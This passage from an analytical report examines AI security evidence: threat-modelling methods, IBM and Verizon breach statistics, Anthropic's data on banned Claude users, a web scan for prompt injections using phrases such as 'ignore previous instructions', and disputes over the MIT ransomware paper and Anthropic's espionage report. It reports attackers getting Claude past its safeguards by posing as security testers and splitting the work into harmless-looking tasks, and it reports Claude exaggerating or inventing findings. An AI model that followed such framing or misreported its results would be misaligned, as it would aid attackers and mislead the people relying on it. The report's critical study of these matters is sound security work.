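Using all three methods would have covered no more categories than using ThreatFinderAI alone, but the methods differed in where they placed a threat. For example, the AI-as-a-Service Framework linked the disclosure of sensitive information to all four processes, ADMIn linked it to three data flows leaving those processes, and ThreatFinderAI linked it to both.

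Two of the missing categories, excessive agency and supply chain, are in the top four of OWASP's 2026 ranking. Misinformation, also missing, ranks lower, but in this system a false statement in a generated report could go straight to a customer.

The supply chain gap arose because the methods' threat lists and diagrams had no specific place for outside software libraries or container images (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). The company also used outside language model services instead of developing its own models, so the gap included a part of the system it could not inspect. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest generating diagrams partly from the lists of components that developers already keep.

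The human-centred gap concerns people who trust a model's output too much. A data flow diagram can show a report going from the model to a customer without showing whether anyone is supposed to check it. The researchers want future methods to mark where false output could spread, who has to check it, and where relying on it would be dangerous. At the boiler company, this would mean including the clerk who approves refunds in the diagram and asking what happens if the clerk approves everything.

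One case is enough to show that a method can miss a whole category. The supply chain gap would probably recur at other companies, because it comes from the methods themselves. The case is much weaker evidence for choosing between methods. ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn covered the same number of categories, and the third method covered only one fewer, although that one was prompt injection. The researchers also had to decide which OWASP category each threat belonged to and left out unclear matches, so a more generous reading could have raised the totals.

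The study also didn't measure how many real weaknesses each method found, which would have required attacking the system or at least having a list of its known flaws. A method could cover a category with a warning too vague to act on, or flag dozens of threats that don't exist.

### What the developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on all seven questions, with especially good ratings for finding threats specific to generative AI and for the effort that regular use would take. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people, which fits the gaps in the table.

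The developers' ratings of the methods didn't always match the threats each method covered. They named prompt injection among the most valuable threats the methods found, and one called it "a real eye-opener". Yet for identifying important threats, they rated the AI-as-a-Service Framework, which missed prompt injection, above ADMIn, which found it. The researchers suggest that ADMIn scored lower because a third of it concerns attacks on models, which mattered less to a company that didn't develop its own models. The other two methods also described threats in more detail than ADMIn.

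None of the seven developers had to apply the methods, so their ratings of effort are predictions. Three of the study's authors work for CREATUM, a German company. If that is the company in the case study, the developers were rating a report that their own colleagues had helped to produce. The sample is also very small and comes from a single team. Even if seven randomly chosen developers all agreed with a statement, the share of all developers who agree could be as low as 59% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval).

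Their comments are more useful than their averages because they identify practical obstacles. Their requests were modest: templates or checklists, a short training session, clear responsibility for each threat, and a connection to the ticketing system they already used to track work. The connection matters because a threat without a ticket may well go unfixed.

A checklist would also help fill the gaps in coverage. After going through its diagram, the boiler company could read OWASP's list and ask where each entry might apply to its assistant. But a team could cover all nine categories just by copying them out, so it would still have to describe each threat in enough detail for a developer to fix it.

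The company can roughly estimate how many threats it has missed by asking two people to list threats separately. Suppose one finds 12, the other finds 10, and eight appear on both lists. If they worked independently and every threat was equally easy to find, the total would be about 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. Together they found 14, so perhaps one is missing. The estimate will be too low if both use methods that miss the same threats, so one should start from the diagram and the other from a list of the company's suppliers and the people who rely on the assistant's answers.

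## What do breach studies show so far?

Breach studies record past incidents at many companies, and two annual ones now include figures on AI. In IBM's 2026 study, about one in five breached organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and victims reported that attackers had used AI in one in four malicious breaches. Verizon, working with Anthropic, found that criminals mostly use AI for methods that defenders already know.

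### How IBM's study works

According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study, and IBM sponsored it and analysed the results. All 602 organisations studied had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026.

Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the researchers held 3,558 interviews, about six per organisation, in 16 countries and regions. They chose the organisations by judgement instead of at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. They think the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes, and they did not test whether those that declined to take part were different. They study a new set of organisations each year, so a change between 2025 and 2026 may partly reflect who took part.

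Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the breaches studied ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records. That range leaves out small leaks, such as the boiler company's assistant sending one customer's invoice to another, and very large ones, such as a theft of 50 million accounts.

A sample of breached organisations cannot show how likely a breach is, but people often mistake its percentages for probabilities. In an appendix to Verizon's study, the cyber risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue gives the example of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until they pay. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches Verizon analysed, but that does not mean a company has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack.

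IBM's percentages are also shares of companies that had a breach. In a hypothetical year when 50 out of 1,000 companies have a breach, if 21% of those 50 have a breach of an AI system, that is about ten companies, or 1% of the 1,000.

### Breaches of AI models and applications

The share of organisations reporting a breach of an AI model or application rose to 21% in 2026. It was 13% a year earlier, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

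If both samples had been random, a rise of this size would be very unlikely to be chance, but it could have causes other than more dangerous attacks. More organisations probably had AI systems to attack in the second year. Better detection could also explain part of the rise. In the 2025 study, another 8% of organisations did not know whether they had been compromised in this way. If all of them had been, which is an extreme assumption, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%.

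The category also covers much more than attacks on a model. Baker Donelson describes it as the compromise of AI systems, training data or infrastructure. The two most common types were compromised applications, programming interfaces or plug-ins (27%) and mistakes in the settings of cloud services that run AI (also 27%). If the boiler company left its document store open to the internet, a thief could copy everything in it without sending the assistant a message.

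| Type of AI incident | Average cost of the breach ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Model inversion (working out training data from a model's answers) | 6.07 |
| Prompt injection | 5.89 |
| Cloud settings that affect AI | 5.25 |
| Malicious models | 4.94 |
| Model evasion (inputs that make a model misjudge them) | 4.72 |
| Compromised applications, interfaces or plug-ins | 4.37 |

The average cost of all breaches in the study was $4.99 million. Prompt injection was therefore expensive when it occurred, though less common than the two leading types. OWASP's records also contain few prompt injections, but victims may again have reported some of them under another type, such as a compromised plug-in.

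The costs are a weak basis for ranking the threats. About 126 organisations reported an AI breach (21% of 602), and 27% of those is only about 34. The averages for the rarer types must rest on even fewer cases, so one very expensive breach could change the order. Ponemon also estimates costs from interviews instead of taking them from company accounts.

IBM found similar incident rates for open-source AI and AI from outside vendors. This less prominent result may be more useful to the boiler company, which rents its model. Renting from a well-known supplier may have other advantages, but nothing in this study suggests that it makes a breach less likely.

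### Why the 92% needs a comparison

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations that had an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. These controls determine who can use a model or its data, and what they can do with it. The figure is evidence that missing controls lead to breaches only if fewer than 92% of other organisations lacked them.

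Across IBM's whole sample, only 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data, which leaves 60% that did not. This allows a rough comparison if the figures being compared measure the same thing.

| | AI breach | No AI breach | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| AI access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |
| Share without controls | 92% | 51% | 60% |

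IBM did not publish this table. The counts come from applying its percentages to 602 organisations and rounding.

Of the organisations that had an AI breach, 92% lacked access controls, compared with about 51% of those that had no AI breach. Among organisations without controls, 32% had an AI breach (116 of 361), compared with 4% of those with controls (10 of 241). This nearly eightfold difference supports access controls, but a reader could not have learned this from the 92% alone.

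The calculation fails if the two questions define access controls differently, which they may well do. The 92% refers to "proper" controls, which include role-based access (permissions that depend on a person's job) and a second login step, according to Emerging Europe. The 40% may refer to access controls of any kind. If so, a company that protects its assistant with one shared password could count as having controls in one question and lacking proper ones in the other.

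If only half of the 241 organisations with controls had proper ones, the rates would be about 24% without proper controls and 8% with them, a threefold difference. If only one in five of them had proper controls, 92% of the whole sample would lack them and the difference would disappear.

Hindsight could also inflate the 92%. Someone whose AI system has been breached is likely to conclude that its controls were not proper, while someone with the same controls and no AI breach has less reason to criticise them. But some organisations in the sample may not use AI. They would have no AI access controls and no AI breaches, which would make missing controls look safer than they are.

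Even a real difference would not prove that the controls prevented breaches, because organisations that restrict access to their AI probably take other precautions too. IBM also sells identity and access products, so it benefits from this finding. The boiler company still has good reason to restrict access to its assistant, even if the true difference is smaller than eightfold, because access controls are cheap compared with a breach.

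### Attackers who use AI

IBM reports that one in four malicious breaches involved AI-enabled attacks, which it describes as a 56% increase. The 2025 figure was 16%, but IBM's release that year called it a share of the "breaches studied", which may also include accidents and system failures. If so, the like-for-like increase was smaller than 56%.

In IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), victims had to judge whether their attackers had used AI, and 11% could not tell. Deepfakes and other impersonation made up 45% of the AI-enabled attacks, AI-enabled malware 19% and phishing 17%. Deepfakes could lead the list partly because they are easier to recognise afterwards. A finance clerk who paid an invoice after a call from a fake director will probably find out that the voice was artificial, but one who clicked a link in a well-written email may never learn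 whether AI wrote it.

Malicious breaches in which attackers used AI cost $6.04 million on average, compared with $5.03 million for those without it. AI may have made these attacks more damaging, but the victims were probably different too. IBM reports that 62% of AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure sectors, especially finance and energy, and the average breach in financial services cost about $6.3 million. Attackers may use AI more often against companies that have more to lose.

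Verizon's study is much larger, with over 22,000 breaches, and it classifies them by how the attacker first got in. Exploiting a software vulnerability became the most common way in, rising from 20% to 31% of breaches. Stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, though the figure would have been 16% if Verizon had not started counting pretexting separately. Pretexting means inventing a story to win someone's trust, often over the phone.

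In its press release, Verizon links the rise in exploited vulnerabilities to AI, which it says has cut the time defenders have to respond from months to hours. The study's own figures on repairs suggest another cause, since attackers would have found more unfixed flaws even if none of them had used AI. In 2025, the typical organisation had to fix 16 vulnerabilities from a US government list of known exploited flaws, up from 11 the year before. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

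AI could also have contributed by helping people find flaws and write attacks faster, but counting entry points cannot separate this cause from the other. Verizon's researchers doubted that victims would notice an attacker's use of AI, so they looked for evidence on the attackers' side.

### What banned accounts used AI for

Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 Claude users it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic had matched their requests to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods for attacking ordinary computer systems. ATLAS is the equivalent catalogue for attacks on AI.

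The median user sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Verizon measured how unusual the techniques were by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used each one. The median count was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

The attackers mostly used AI for familiar tasks, such as disguising a malicious file or removing traces afterwards. Security products already look for many of these methods. A company whose defences work against them does not need entirely new defences when an attacker uses AI, though it may need to react faster.

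ATT&CK lists known techniques, so Anthropic would have had no entry to match to a new one. Verizon acknowledges that "rare" here means uncommon within the catalogue. The result is good evidence that most of these users asked for help with well-known methods, but it does not show that nobody invented a new one.

Phishing accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, yet its share of breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may help weak attackers write competent emails without making those emails more successful than the ones other criminals already send. This is plausible, but the number of phishing breaches could still have risen, because phishing's share would stay at 16% if phishing breaches and all other breaches both doubled.

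Exploiting vulnerabilities made up another 32% of the AI-assisted methods of gaining access. The breach data for this method moved in the same direction, which Verizon finds concerning. The two sets of figures still don't show that any of the 793 users caused any of the breaches.

### Do Verizon and Anthropic disagree?

Anthropic later published a longer analysis of its own, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It extended the data from 11 months to 12 and focused more on what attackers do after they get into a network.

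| | Verizon's analysis with Anthropic | Anthropic's longer analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Banned users or accounts | 793 | 832 |
| Median number of techniques | 15 | 16 |
| Observations | 9,897 | 13,873 |
| Main emphasis | Most techniques are familiar | Use in later stages of an attack is growing |

The longer analysis has 40% more observations but only 5% more accounts, so the two probably count observations differently. Combining their percentages could be misleading.

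*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's summary for a wider audience, reports that attackers' use of AI shifted from getting into systems to working inside them. AI-assisted account discovery (finding which accounts exist on a compromised network) rose by 8.9%, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic rated 56% of the users in the second half of the year as medium risk or higher, up from 33% in the first half.

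These findings are compatible with Verizon's, because a technique used late in an attack isn't necessarily rare. Account discovery, for example, happens late in an attack but is very familiar to defenders. An attacker could move from writing phishing emails to searching a network without ever using a rare technique.

The risk ratings look harder to reconcile. Verizon reports that Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 users as high or critical risk. If the ratings used the same scale, nearly all of the 56% must have been medium risk. But the two ratings may not be comparable, because Verizon says its scale includes which Claude product a person used, while Guru and colleagues describe a new score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact.

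The shift to later stages is also smaller than the summary suggests. Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques changed little over the year and that early stages still dominated. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used AI to write malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others on the same network), which made up 0.7% of all observations.

Part of the rise in risk may come from how it was measured. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their score also gives the most weight to activities such as lateral movement and stealing stored passwords, so more of that activity automatically raises scores. The rise from 33% to 56% therefore shows that Anthropic caught more people doing things it considers dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that the average attacker caused more harm.

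Both analyses can miss how much of an attack the model carries out, as Anthropic's most serious case shows. The China-linked group that used Claude Code for espionage employed 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each employed about as many. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum score of 100 because it had built software that let the model carry out much of the attack itself, including choosing what to do next. ATT&CK has no entry for that kind of automation, so a count of rare techniques would make the operation look ordinary even though people had to do unusually little of the work.

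Both analyses cover only people whom Anthropic caught misusing Claude, so they omit attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours people who left long records of their work. The data are valuable because no outsider could collect them, but the people in them may have been less careful than attackers who avoided detection.

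### Data that staff give away

IBM's 2026 study reports that incidents involving shadow AI affected 43% of organisations, up from 20% the year before. The average cost of these breaches rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million.

As with the other trends, the wording may account for some of the increase. In its 2025 release, IBM reported that one in five organisations had a breach "due to" shadow AI. The 2026 figure, as Emerging Europe describes it, covers security incidents "involving" shadow AI, which is a broader category. Only 49% of the 2026 incidents led to data loss or compromise. Those incidents affected about 21% of all the organisations, almost the same as the previous year's 20%. If the older figure counted only such incidents, there may have been hardly any increase.

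Verizon has better evidence that staff use of AI is growing, because its data comes from software on company devices instead of interviews. The share of employees who regularly use AI (at least once every 15 days), approved or not, rose from 15% to 45% in a year. The share of users with non-corporate accounts fell from 72% to 67%, but if those shares also applied to regular users, the proportion of all employees who regularly used AI through such an account rose from about 11% to 30%.

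Verizon also had records from data loss prevention software, which detects sensitive information leaving a company. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action in these records, and its share of those actions had grown fourfold. In 3.2% of the cases involving AI tools, the material included research or technical documents.

AI browser extensions can expose data that staff never paste into a chatbot. At the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unapproved AI extensions, many of which collect the pages a person visits. If a clerk at the boiler company installed one to help with spelling, it might also read every customer record the clerk opened, even if the clerk followed a rule against pasting customer data into chatbots.

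Only 29% of the organisations in IBM's data regularly checked for unapproved AI, down from 34% in 2025. The drop may be due to the new sample, but the share was low in both years.

### What the dates leave out

Verizon's breach data end in October 2025, IBM's in February 2026 and Anthropic's in March 2026, all before AISI's April results for Claude Mythos Preview. None of the three datasets can show what attackers did with models that strong. Verizon's researchers warned that their assessment of AI "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published".

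To update its study, IBM ran a second survey in May 2026, which 456 of the 602 organisations answered. Of the 356 that had heard about the new models, 85% planned to spend more on security. In the original study, 64% of organisations planned to spend more after their breach. The two groups are different, and the survey measured intentions, so it shows that security managers were worried but not whether attacks had increased.

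The next edition of Verizon's study will help only a little. If Verizon keeps to its usual calendar, that edition will cover November 2025 to October 2026, which includes about seven months after Mythos Preview's first results but less than two months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Companies may have to wait until 2028 for breach statistics on the December 2026 models.

### What the two studies add up to

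IBM and Verizon together cover all three meanings of AI security risk, but not equally well.

| Risk | IBM | Verizon | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 21% of breached organisations reported one | No category of their own among its seven incident patterns | How often companies that use AI have such a breach |
| AI-enabled attacks | Victims reported AI in 25% of malicious breaches | What 793 banned users asked Claude to do | How many breaches would have failed without AI |
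| Shadow AI | 43% of breached organisations reported an incident | Regular staff use of AI, approved or not, rose to 45% | How often the exposed data caused harm |

The evidence on attacks against AI systems is the thinnest, since it comes from about 126 organisations in one study. It establishes that such breaches happen and that many involve ordinary weaknesses in plug-ins and cloud settings. Verizon's data could include similar cases that no one can identify. If an attacker used a stolen password to reach the boiler company's assistant, for example, the breach would look like any other case of stolen credentials.

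The studies agree more about AI-enabled attacks than their headlines suggest. The victims in IBM's study mostly described impersonation, malware and phishing, and the users Anthropic banned mostly asked for help with well-known techniques. Neither study provides much evidence that AI had created a new kind of attack by early 2026. But familiar attacks can still reach more companies if they cost less to carry out, and neither study measures how many attempts each company faced.

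There is good evidence that the use of shadow AI is growing, but not that the harm from it is. Verizon can see data leaving a device but usually cannot see what happens to it afterwards. The organisations IBM studied did report losses, but the study included only organisations that had already had a breach.

IBM's 21%, 25% and 43% can't be added together to get the share of breaches that involved AI, because the 25% has a different denominator and one event can count towards all three. For example, a clerk might paste the password for the boiler company's assistant into an unapproved chatbot, and a thief who obtained the password might use another model to search the company's orders. This single incident would count as shadow AI, an AI-enabled attack and a breach of an AI application.

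## How do vendors' claims about threats compare with independent research?

IBM, Verizon and many of the other organisations that publish figures on AI threats also sell security services. Independent researchers have studied some of the same questions, and their results often sound less alarming. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. University research is not always more reliable, however. In 2025, MIT's business school published and then withdrew a paper that attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI.

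### How common are prompt injections?

If the boiler company let its assistant read web pages, it would want to know how many pages contain an injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news stories that only discuss such attacks, the study confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

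The larger totals, 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, include results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Khodayari and colleagues use only the Common Crawl results to estimate how common injections are. Dividing 11,722 by 1.2 billion gives roughly one page in 100,000, but this mixes results from a targeted search with results from a broad one.

Most of these injections came from the people who run the websites.

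| Who placed the injection | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone whose material the site publishes, such as a job advert | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Many website operators seem to be defending their pages against programs that copy or summarise them. The most common instruction is to return random numbers, which would spoil a summary but not steal anything. Less innocent examples include instructions to trust no other source on the page's topic or to send the user to a different website. Only 127 pages, or about one in nine million, contained text that a stranger had planted in a comment on someone else's site, which is the case security teams usually worry about.

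Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on such pages. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter an injection about every four months, and at the 8% rate it would follow one about every four years.

That estimate understates the risk. A search for stock phrases misses any injection with unusual wording, and a careful attacker would avoid those phrases. Agents don't read pages at random, so an attacker can put the text where a particular agent is likely to find it. Common Crawl also contains no private email, and an attacker can reach the boiler company's assistant just by emailing it.

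Security products run inside companies, so their telemetry can cover some of what a web archive misses. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) states that high-risk generative AI prompts doubled over the past year. The report introduces this figure alongside unapproved applications, as part of the exposure that companies create by adopting AI. The figure therefore seems to concern mainly shadow AI, and the prompts it counts aren't necessarily prompt injections.

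The doubling in Check Point's report could refer to the number of risky prompts or to their share of all prompts. If the number doubled while staff use of AI tripled, as it did in Verizon's data, the share fell by a third. If the share doubled, staff became much more careless or began using AI for more sensitive work. The report's introduction, the part people are most likely to quote, doesn't specify which doubled. The count can also rise because the vendor adopts a stricter rule for flagging prompts as risky or gains a new group of customers.

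The scan is therefore good evidence about crude injections on public pages, and telemetry is better evidence about what passes through certain companies' systems, but neither measures harm. A vendor could answer the boiler company's real question by publishing how many emails its product examined, how many injections people confirmed by hand, and how many of those changed what an assistant did.

### Four in five organisations, or one in five?

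*Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues* (Hale, July 2026) covered a report in which four in five companies had experienced "an AI security incident or vulnerability". In IBM's study from the same year, only about one in five organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application.

The word "vulnerability" probably explains most of this gap. A company that tests its assistant, finds that the assistant can see too many orders and fixes the problem has had a vulnerability, so it would count towards the four in five even though nothing bad happened. A company that never looked might not count at all. Both headlines would be true of the same 100 companies if 80 had found a weakness or suffered an incident, 45 of those 80 had suffered an incident, and 20 of those 45 had suffered a breach.

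The wording "have experienced" also sets no time limit, while IBM asked about breaches within a single year. If a company had a 20% chance of an incident each year, and the years were independent, it would have a 49% chance of at least one over three years.

IBM's sample should push its figure in the other direction, because everyone in it had already had a breach of some kind. The definition of the event therefore looks even more important.

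#### Who answers, and what they know

Even a survey with a clear question can mislead, because people who have had an incident may be more willing to answer. Suppose a vendor writes to 10,000 companies, 2,000 of which have had an incident. If 20% of those reply, but only 5% of the rest do, the vendor receives 400 replies from each group. It would report that half of companies have had an incident when the true share is a fifth, and writing to more companies would not correct the error if the reply rates stayed the same.

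Mistaken answers distort survey results most when the event is rare. If 20 out of 1,000 respondents have had an AI breach, and 5% of the other 980 say yes because they misunderstood the question, about 69 respondents will report a breach instead of 20.

Surveys of victims can also undercount attacks that used AI, because some companies may be too embarrassed to report them and others may not know AI was involved. Check Point Research examined intrusions in which attackers had used AI. In most of them, the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring revealed the AI's role, rather than the victim's own defences. A survey of victims would have missed many of these cases.

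Some surveys measure only how worried respondents are. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, describes a survey sponsored by the security vendor CrowdStrike, in which 38% of 1,100 security leaders ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. This result helps show what security leaders will pay for, but it provides very little evidence about what attackers do. Leaders who read alarming surveys may also give more alarmed answers to the next one.

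### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

In the April 2025 working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of them worked at MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, and two at Safe Security, a company that sells software for measuring cyber risk. By September the news site SecureWorld was repeating the figure, and in October security specialists began to criticize it.

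The study labelled certain criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups as AI-enabled. It did not examine the 2,811 attacks themselves for signs of AI. If a group had used a chatbot once to improve an email, all its attacks that year would have been counted.

The total is also suspect. The paper presents 2,811 as all the ransomware events recorded in 2023 and 2024, but in a later table, ten groups' attacks in 2024 alone add up to 2,811.

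| Group | Attacks in 2024 | In the 80.83%? |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes |
| *Eight groups together* | *2,272* | |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| *All ten groups* | *2,811* | |

The 80.83% is almost certainly eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups, excluding all other ransomware groups. The paper's heading above that table labels all ten groups "AI associated", and counting them all that way would make the figure 100%.

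The evidence for the labels was no better. The paper cites advisories from CISA, the US cyber security agency, for several groups, but Gooding found that none of them mention AI. For Akira, it cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. The paper used this forecast to classify 314 attacks from the year before. It also says that LockBit's software uses AI to start encrypting files at night or at weekends, but ordinary software can do this without AI. Its examples of AI-powered attacks include WannaCry, a worm from 2017.

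Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who follows many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He objected that REvil, another of the paper's examples, was active before the boom in generative AI and that none of the cited sources said the group used AI to set ransoms.

The evidence of AI use is strongest for FunkSec. Check Point Research found that the group had probably used AI to help build its encryption tool. If FunkSec were the only one of the ten groups to use AI, the paper's method would give 2.6% instead of 80.83%.

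#### Ties, withdrawal and reply

The paper's title page disclosed that two of its authors worked for Safe Security. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics also alleged that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which funded the collaboration. Gooding adds that companies pay to take part in the MIT programme behind the paper, and that a lack of openness about funding and review led readers to assume that other academics had checked it. Gooding writes for Socket, which also sells security products, but readers can check the CISA advisories for mentions of AI themselves.

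MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. Siegel told reporters that the authors were updating it, and that their main points were that criminals' use of AI is growing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. Those points are reasonable, but the paper had claimed to have already measured that use. An editor's note on Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, the MIT Sloan article that had promoted the research, said the paper was "being updated". The note was still there in May 2026, and no revised paper seems to have appeared.

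Some critics went too far in the other direction. Beaumont and others said they had never seen an AI ransomware incident, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. Check Point Research explains that criminals usually use AI to write the malware, and the finished program contains no AI, so investigators may find no trace of it. Nobody knows what share of ransomware attacks involved AI in 2024, and the withdrawn paper didn't help answer that question.

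### The dispute over Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that September. Anthropic identified the attackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. They told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless by itself.

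Anthropic says Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed and number of requests, but it doesn't define the unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results, which would put Claude's share of the time at around 96%. Its share of the important decisions would be much lower, because people chose the targets, approved the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

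Critics mostly complained that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. Intrusion reports normally include indicators of compromise, such as web addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can search their networks for the same attacker, but Anthropic's report had none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who listed other omissions, such as the names of the attackers' tools and a mapping to MITRE's catalogue of techniques. The article contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity also believed that a China-linked group was using language models, but it supplied indicators and explained that no single piece of evidence could prove this.

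Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had published the weights of its own models and stood to lose from such rules, so LeCun had an interest too, but neither side's interest settles whether the attack happened.

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* offers the best defence of such reports. Only the company that runs a model can see how attackers use it, so the developer's account is often the only one available. Forrester says these reports are marketing, because they let a developer show that it caught and stopped the attackers, but argues that security teams can still learn from them. Anthropic also disclosed some unflattering details about Claude, which often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented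 them, for example by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) took the report seriously, calling the incident consequential for US security in a letter asking Anthropic to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous abilities, appeared before two of the committee's subcommittees that December. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, Graham repeated the 80–90% estimate. The letter cites Anthropic's conclusions and Graham worked for the company, so both accounts rely on Anthropic's logs and neither independently confirms the report.

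Two later developments make the story more believable. In 2026 Guru and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the group had used 30 techniques from MITRE's catalogue, which partly supplies the mapping that djnn wanted. AISI's tests also showed models taking over whole simulated networks by April 2026, so it is quite plausible that an older model broke into a few real ones while people chose the targets and checked its results. But these tests cannot confirm who the attackers were or how much of the work they did themselves. Readers can reasonably accept that someone used Claude for a serious campaign and still treat the 80–90% as one company's estimate.

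The dispute matters less for the boiler company than it might seem. Anthropic reports that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on widely available security testing tools. The usual defences are the same whether a person or a model runs those tools, although a model can make more attempts in an hour.

### How figures change as people repeat them

Siegel and colleagues wrote in the body of their paper that 80.83% of ransomware events "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the attackers, but their title says the attacks themselves "are AI-Driven". In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) then told SecureWorld's readers that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic wasn't theoretical. Sivesind repeated the title's claim fairly accurately, so the fault lies mostly with the paper. Readers who saw only the article couldn't tell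 that the figure was based on which groups carried out the attacks.

Details also change in specialists' accounts. Anthropic described roughly 30 targets in several countries, but *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's SANS Institute article about the congressional hearing, refers to "approximately 30 US targets".

Verizon's 31% is especially easy to misreport. It is the share of breaches that began when an attacker exploited a software vulnerability. Verizon's press release discusses the rise in that share together with the speed that AI gives attackers, so someone summarizing it could easily write that 31% of breaches are AI-related. That would mean more than 6,800 of the study's 22,000 breaches, a count Verizon did not make. The 31% would include a breach in which the attacker exploited an old flaw with a tool written years before chatbots existed.

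| What the source measured | What it can turn into | What the change adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by groups that the authors labelled as AI users | Attacks powered by AI | AI in every attack |
| Roughly 30 targets in several countries | About 30 US targets | A nationality |
| Breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability | AI-related breaches | A cause |

All three changes make the claim more specific, so it sounds better informed. As people repeat the changed version, the original becomes harder to see. If a salesperson shows the boiler company three articles with the same percentage, the company should check whether the articles all cite the same report.

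### Which flaws AI companies want to hear about

Independent researchers can add to the public record only if companies let them report what they find. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 96 (36%) gave outsiders no way to report a security flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

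The policies were much more welcoming to some flaws than to others.

| Type of problem | How often it was in scope |
|---|---|
| Failures of ordinary security goals, such as access to data without permission | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination (false output) | 17% |

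This is partly reasonable, because a company can fix a flaw that exposes its customers' data, but it cannot repair a model so that it never makes a false statement, and it might receive thousands of reports of wrong answers. It becomes a problem when a false answer has consequences. If the boiler company found that its supplier's model kept telling customers to relight a faulty boiler, many suppliers' security teams would say that they were not responsible for handling it.

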